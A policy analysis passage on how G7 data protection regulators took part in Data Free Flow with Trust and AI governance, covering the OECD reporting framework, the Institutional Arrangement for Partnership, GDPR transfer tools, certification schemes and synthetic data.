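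The revision brings the questions somewhat closer to the regulators' statement. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations can select personal data protection assessments as a way they identify risks. Another question gives removing personal information from training data as an example of a data quality measure. The main privacy question offers four specific options: explaining data practices, using security controls such as encryption, giving business customers privacy settings, and applying privacy-enhancing technologies. Organisations must also describe their main privacy measures and the standards they apply.

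None of the four options concerns a person's right to have data corrected or erased. The question on intellectual property has eleven specific options, including a contact point where creators can complain about outputs that infringe their rights. The form has no similar option for people like the woman in Lyon, though a company could choose to mention them under "other" or in its written answer.

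Version 2.0 mentions privacy regulators as possible recipients of reports about risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Organisations can indicate whether supervisory authorities, "e.g., data protection authorities", always have access to their reporting channels or only when relevant. These answers record what organisations do and give regulators no role in running the framework. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page credits governments, companies, academics, civil society and research institutions with helping develop it. The page does not mention privacy regulators separately, though they could have taken part under "governments".

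The privacy regulators could still affect the framework from outside. Under the pilot rules for version 2.0, an organisation may lose its place on the OECD's public list if its conduct does not match its report. The rules do not specify who must establish the mismatch, and the OECD does not investigate the substance of reports. A data protection authority can investigate, and a public ruling that a company had mishandled personal data would give the OECD a reason to look again at the company's report.

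## Data Free Flow with Trust and the regulators' part in it

The ministers gave the privacy regulators a clearer role in their work on data flows than in their work on AI. In April 2023 they named the roundtable as a channel for sharing knowledge and asked for data protection authorities to take part in a new body that would put Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) into practice. Nearly eighteen months later, the regulators were still asking to be included in that body.

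### From Davos to the 2023 partnership

Abe Shinzo, then Japan's prime minister, proposed Data Free Flow with Trust at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019. The G20 leaders took it up in Osaka that June and agreed that addressing concerns about privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security would help data to flow and strengthen the trust of consumers and businesses. They did not settle whose rules counted as trustworthy, which probably made it easier for governments with very different laws to support the idea.

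Kono Taro, Japan's digital minister in 2023, later explained the reasoning behind the proposal in *Data Free Flow With Trust* (Kono, 2025). He wrote that the EU had built its rules around privacy and human rights, the United States gave companies more freedom, and China was creating an authoritarian system. A single global regime seemed impossible in the short term, so Japan wanted practical cooperation between countries with common values. One obstacle was that governments dealt with data separately under trade, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property policy. Another was that any number of people can use the same data at once, which makes it harder to apply the reciprocal bargains used in trade agreements.

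The G7 turned the idea into a work programme. The ministers' *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership* (2023) describes the programme's history. The 2021 Roadmap covered four areas: data localisation (rules that make companies keep data inside a country), regulatory cooperation, government access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. In the 2022 Action Plan, the ministers promised to gather evidence, build on what national rules had in common, continue regulatory cooperation, promote DFFT in digital trade and share knowledge about international data spaces. They also welcomed Japan's plan to promote regulatory cooperation in 2023, particularly through the regulators' roundtable.

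In Takasaki in April 2023, the G7 ministers concluded that international governance still had gaps because data involves many policy fields. They endorsed the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP), which would bring governments together with companies, academics and other experts, and the G7 leaders endorsed it in May.

### An example: sending customer records abroad

Suppose a hotel company in Milan wants to send guest records to its booking office in Osaka and to a marketing contractor in Texas. The GDPR restricts both transfers, because a company could otherwise avoid EU law by moving its data. The hotel company needs a transfer tool for each.

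The company can send the records to its Osaka office under an adequacy decision, which is a European Commission finding that another country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission adopted one for Japan in 2019, so the transfer needs no additional safeguards. The Osaka office must still follow special Japanese rules for EU data, including limits on passing the records to a third country.

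Sending the records to Texas is harder because the Commission's decision on the United States covers only companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and promise to follow its principles. If the contractor has not joined, the two companies can sign the Commission's model contract clauses, which commit the contractor to protecting the records and give the guests enforceable rights. Because the contract does not bind the American government, the hotel company must also check whether American law would stop the contractor from keeping its promises, for example by letting an intelligence agency demand the records.

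The framework may not last. The EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, largely over American surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current version, arguing that the American court that reviews complaints is not independent and that bulk collection of data violates fundamental rights. He lost in the EU's General Court in 2025 and appealed. The appeal was still pending when Mondaq's *Data transfers in 2025* appeared. If he wins, the hotel company will need a different tool to send the same records to its contractor.

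Certification is another option. An independent body checks the contractor's practices against an approved standard, and the contractor makes binding commitments to follow it. But a certificate from one country's scheme may have no legal effect in another country, a problem the regulators later examined.

### The part the ministers gave the regulators

In their April 2023 declaration, the ministers planned to share knowledge through the OECD, the roundtable, expert groups and other forums. In an annex on their vision for DFFT, they called on the IAP to bring together data governance experts, "including the relevant data protection authorities" (G7, 2023). They wanted these experts to consider subjects including model contract clauses, certification and privacy-enhancing technologies, all of which the regulators were already working on.

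The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities responded in June. They took the declaration as strong support for their cooperation and wrote that they "must have a key role" in the IAP on topics within their competence.

On 1 December 2023, the day of their statement on AI, the G7 ministers issued a separate statement on DFFT (G7, 2023), repeating that the IAP should include the relevant data protection authorities. The attached concept paper lists the authorities alongside government, business, civil society, academia and the technical community. The ministers clearly invited the regulators to take part, but did not give them the "key role" they wanted, because they had no reserved seat or right to be consulted.

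By March 2024, the OECD had set up the IAP in the form of its DFFT Expert Community. The G7 ministers applauded the progress and welcomed "knowledge sharing in the context of G7 data protection authorities' roundtables". In the passage on DFFT, they no longer mentioned the authorities as participants in the IAP.

The regulators were not satisfied. In Rome in October 2024, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities acknowledged that the Expert Community brought together "data protection and privacy stakeholders" and reiterated "the importance of also including the DPAs", meaning themselves. The word "also" suggests that they felt left out, although some regulators may have been taking part individually and the roundtable may have wanted recognition as a group. The regulators did not repeat the request in their main texts on DFFT in 2025 and 2026. The ministers discussed DFFT in December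 2025 and May 2026 without mentioning the regulators.

### Who takes part in the Expert Community

The OECD approved the new arrangement on 4 December 2023, according to the Digital Agency's *第4回国際データガバナンス検討会 事務局説明資料* (2024). The Digital Agency's *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)* describes the arrangement's two levels, an existing committee of governments that makes policy and project groups of officials, experts and stakeholders that advise the committee.

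The Expert Community does not seem to have a public list of members. Kono described them as technological experts and stakeholders from the private sector and academia. One academic member, Mireia Paulo, joined in April 2024, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community*. The OECD's *Cross-border data flows* calls the community a "space for stakeholders". None of these accounts mentions privacy regulators, although a regulator could take part as an official or expert.

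Regulators may also be able to influence the work through the OECD's Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy. According to the university's announcement, the Expert Community supports both this working party and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, reports in *The Agency's participation in international fora* that it actively participates in the working party. A regulator there could therefore comment on the community's work without being a member of the community. The OECD also includes experts from data protection authorities in a separate group on AI and privacy, according to OECD.AI's *AI, Data & Privacy*.

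Japan's own arrangements may help explain why the regulators did not have a larger part. In the Digital Agency's *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026), officials distinguish the IAP from DFFT work on personal information, such as mutual recognition of countries' protections and global company certification, and put the PPC, Japan's privacy regulator, at the centre of that work. The agency's advisory committee on international data governance includes executives from companies such as Mazda and NEC, while the PPC's secretariat attends as an observer. An earlier summary, the Digital Agency's *第1回国際データガバナンス検討会の振り返り* (2024), describes discussion in the IAP as extremely important for harmonising rules and reflecting Japanese companies' needs in them. If Japan saw the IAP mainly as a place to solve companies' problems, it could leave the regulators to work on personal data elsewhere without meaning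 to exclude them.

The Expert Community began with projects on the transparency of national rules, cross-border payments and privacy-enhancing technologies. By March 2026 it had added one on health data. The OECD has created a global repository on privacy-enhancing technologies. In related work with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Japan built a prototype system that compiles member countries' laws and guidelines, and interviewed companies about it. Such a system could help the hotel company find out which rules apply in Bangkok, but it would not give the company legal permission to send data there.

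### What the regulators found about transfer tools

The roundtable's most detailed work on DFFT compares certification under the GDPR with certification under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system, in which approved bodies certify companies against shared privacy requirements. The CBPR system grew out of a scheme run by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). A&O Shearman's *Global policy makers take further steps to support data free flow* cites the UK's application for associate membership, an early sign of the system's spread beyond that region.

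The German and French regulators led the comparison, which the roundtable published in October 2024. They examined transfers between two controllers, organisations that each decide why and how they use personal data. Both systems include principles such as lawfulness, limits on what companies can use data for, security and transparency. But they differ in their legal foundations, structure and purpose, and in their rules on enforcement, legal redress, independent oversight and government access.

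When the Commission approved Japan's protections in 2019, Japan agreed that certification under the APEC scheme would not be enough for a company in Japan to pass EU data to a third country. The Osaka office would therefore need another legal basis, such as a contract, to forward guest records to a certified company in Singapore. A company that improves its security to earn a second certificate still cannot create an independent regulator or change a surveillance law.

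The regulators also tried to define what trust requires. *G7 DPAs and GPA further develop ‘Data Free Flow with Trust’*, by Schlegel of the German regulator, connects the certification comparison with a resolution that the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of privacy regulators, adopted the same month. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Data Free Flow with Trust position paper* (2025), the roundtable affirmed the resolution's seven elements: data protection principles, individual rights, security, rules for onward transfers, limits on government access, independent oversight, and legal remedies. The two certification systems differ most on several of these elements. The roundtable's members have not publicly ranked the two systems. They include the American and Japanese regulators, whose countries take part in Global CBPR.

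The roundtable has done less of its own work on model clauses, although it called them one of the most used transfer tools in the world. The Global Privacy Assembly compared the clauses in 2023 and was updating that comparison a year later. The G7 regulators supported this work and promised to encourage further convergence.

The ICO led the roundtable's hypothetical case study on synthetic data, a privacy-enhancing technology. In the earlier hotel example, the company could generate artificial guest records with similar patterns of bookings and spending, and send those to Texas instead of the real ones. The contractor could study demand without learning who stayed at the hotel. If nobody could identify a real guest from the artificial records, the company might not need a transfer tool.

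A poorly made synthetic dataset might still reveal a guest if, for example, it reproduced the only forty-night booking of a suite. In 2023 the regulators warned that privacy-enhancing technologies were not a "silver bullet" and that organisations still needed to assess the risks case by case. The regulators also found, in their paper on terminology, that countries define anonymous data differently, so one country might treat a dataset as anonymous while another treats it as personal.

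The regulators' next project deals more directly with the hotel company's everyday problem. In their 2026 action plan, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) promised to collect the G7 countries' legal requirements and guidance on data transfers, including the assessments companies must make first. This resembles the Expert Community's transparency project, though the regulators have the advantage of knowing how they enforce their own rules.

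### High protection or fewer barriers

Regulators and industry groups both support DFFT, but they disagree about what should come first. In 2023 the roundtable called a high standard of protection "a fundamental requirement and prerequisite" for free flow. A person in Milan may not know that her records have gone to Texas, and her regulator cannot easily inspect a contractor there. Settling the protection before the transfer is therefore safer than seeking a remedy afterwards. The collapse of the two earlier EU–US arrangements supports this view, since weak protection eventually disrupted business too.

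Companies put more weight on consistent rules. Businesses that the OECD consulted for a report in April 2023 asked for greater transparency, predictability and consistency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Released OECD report Moving forward on Data Free Flow with Trust*. The World Economic Forum's *From Fragmentation to Coordination* (2023) describes how the Forum's business and policy task force also sought ways to make national approaches work together. The OECD's *Mapping commonalities in regulatory approaches to cross-border data transfers* finds that a patchwork of rules makes it more expensive for firms of all sizes to operate globally. If the hotel company pays for three legal opinions on the same contractor, the extra spending does not necessarily protect its guests' data any better.

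Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a barrier. A study for Japan's economy ministry, METI, criticised "digital protectionist" restrictions and the burden that differing national rules place on Japanese companies. The Council of Europe's *Digital cooperation* reports that the chair of the committee for Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, stressed at OECD ministerial talks that legitimate data protection rules are different from data localisation. A localisation law might force the hotel company to keep its records in Italy, while the GDPR lets it send them abroad on certain conditions. But for a small hotel that cannot afford to meet those conditions, the result may be much the same.

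Regulators are unlikely to accept some proposals for simpler rules. At an Internet Governance Forum session in December 2024, a speaker named Greene suggested attaching rights and obligations to data rather than to the people it describes, according to Digital Watch's *WS #102 Harmonising approaches for data free flow with trust*. This might make the rules easier to apply across borders, but European law gives rights to people, and individual rights are among the roundtable's seven elements of trust.

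The two sides are closer to agreement on practical help. In their 2025 position paper, the regulators urged governments to invest in model clauses, certification and online training, particularly for smaller companies. Such tools could give businesses much of the predictability they want without lowering standards. Surveillance laws and access to courts are harder to reconcile, and only governments and parliaments can change them.

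### The link between DFFT and AI

In April 2023, the ministers listed data flows and AI as separate subjects. The Hiroshima code also left out DFFT, although a developer that wants to train a model in Canada on Italian patients' records faces the same kind of transfer problem as the hotel company.

In June 2025, the G7 leaders affirmed the value of DFFT "in enabling trusted AI development and use" in their statement on AI. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities welcomed this two days after the leaders' summit. In December, the G7 ministers wrote that they wanted to promote AI that "is enabled through Data Free Flow with Trust". The next day, the regulators included support for this aim in their action plan.

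Canada, Japan and the OECD held an expert workshop and a high-level roundtable on privacy-enhancing technologies and AI in 2025. In their December declaration, the ministers cited both events and the OECD's repository, acknowledged that small companies might need help with the cost of these technologies, and called for more regulatory certainty. They did not mention the privacy regulators' synthetic-data case study, which was on a closely related subject. The work on privacy-enhancing technologies had been one of the Expert Community's first projects, so it would probably have continued without the leaders' statement on AI.

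The connection was looser in May 2026, when the G7 ministers set out their priorities for AI and immediately afterwards reaffirmed DFFT as a basis for digital innovation in general. They announced no new measure on data flows. In June, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities promised to keep discussing transfer rules and government access to personal data. In these texts, neither group proposed a common tool for transferring AI training data, so the developer in Canada would still have to use existing tools.
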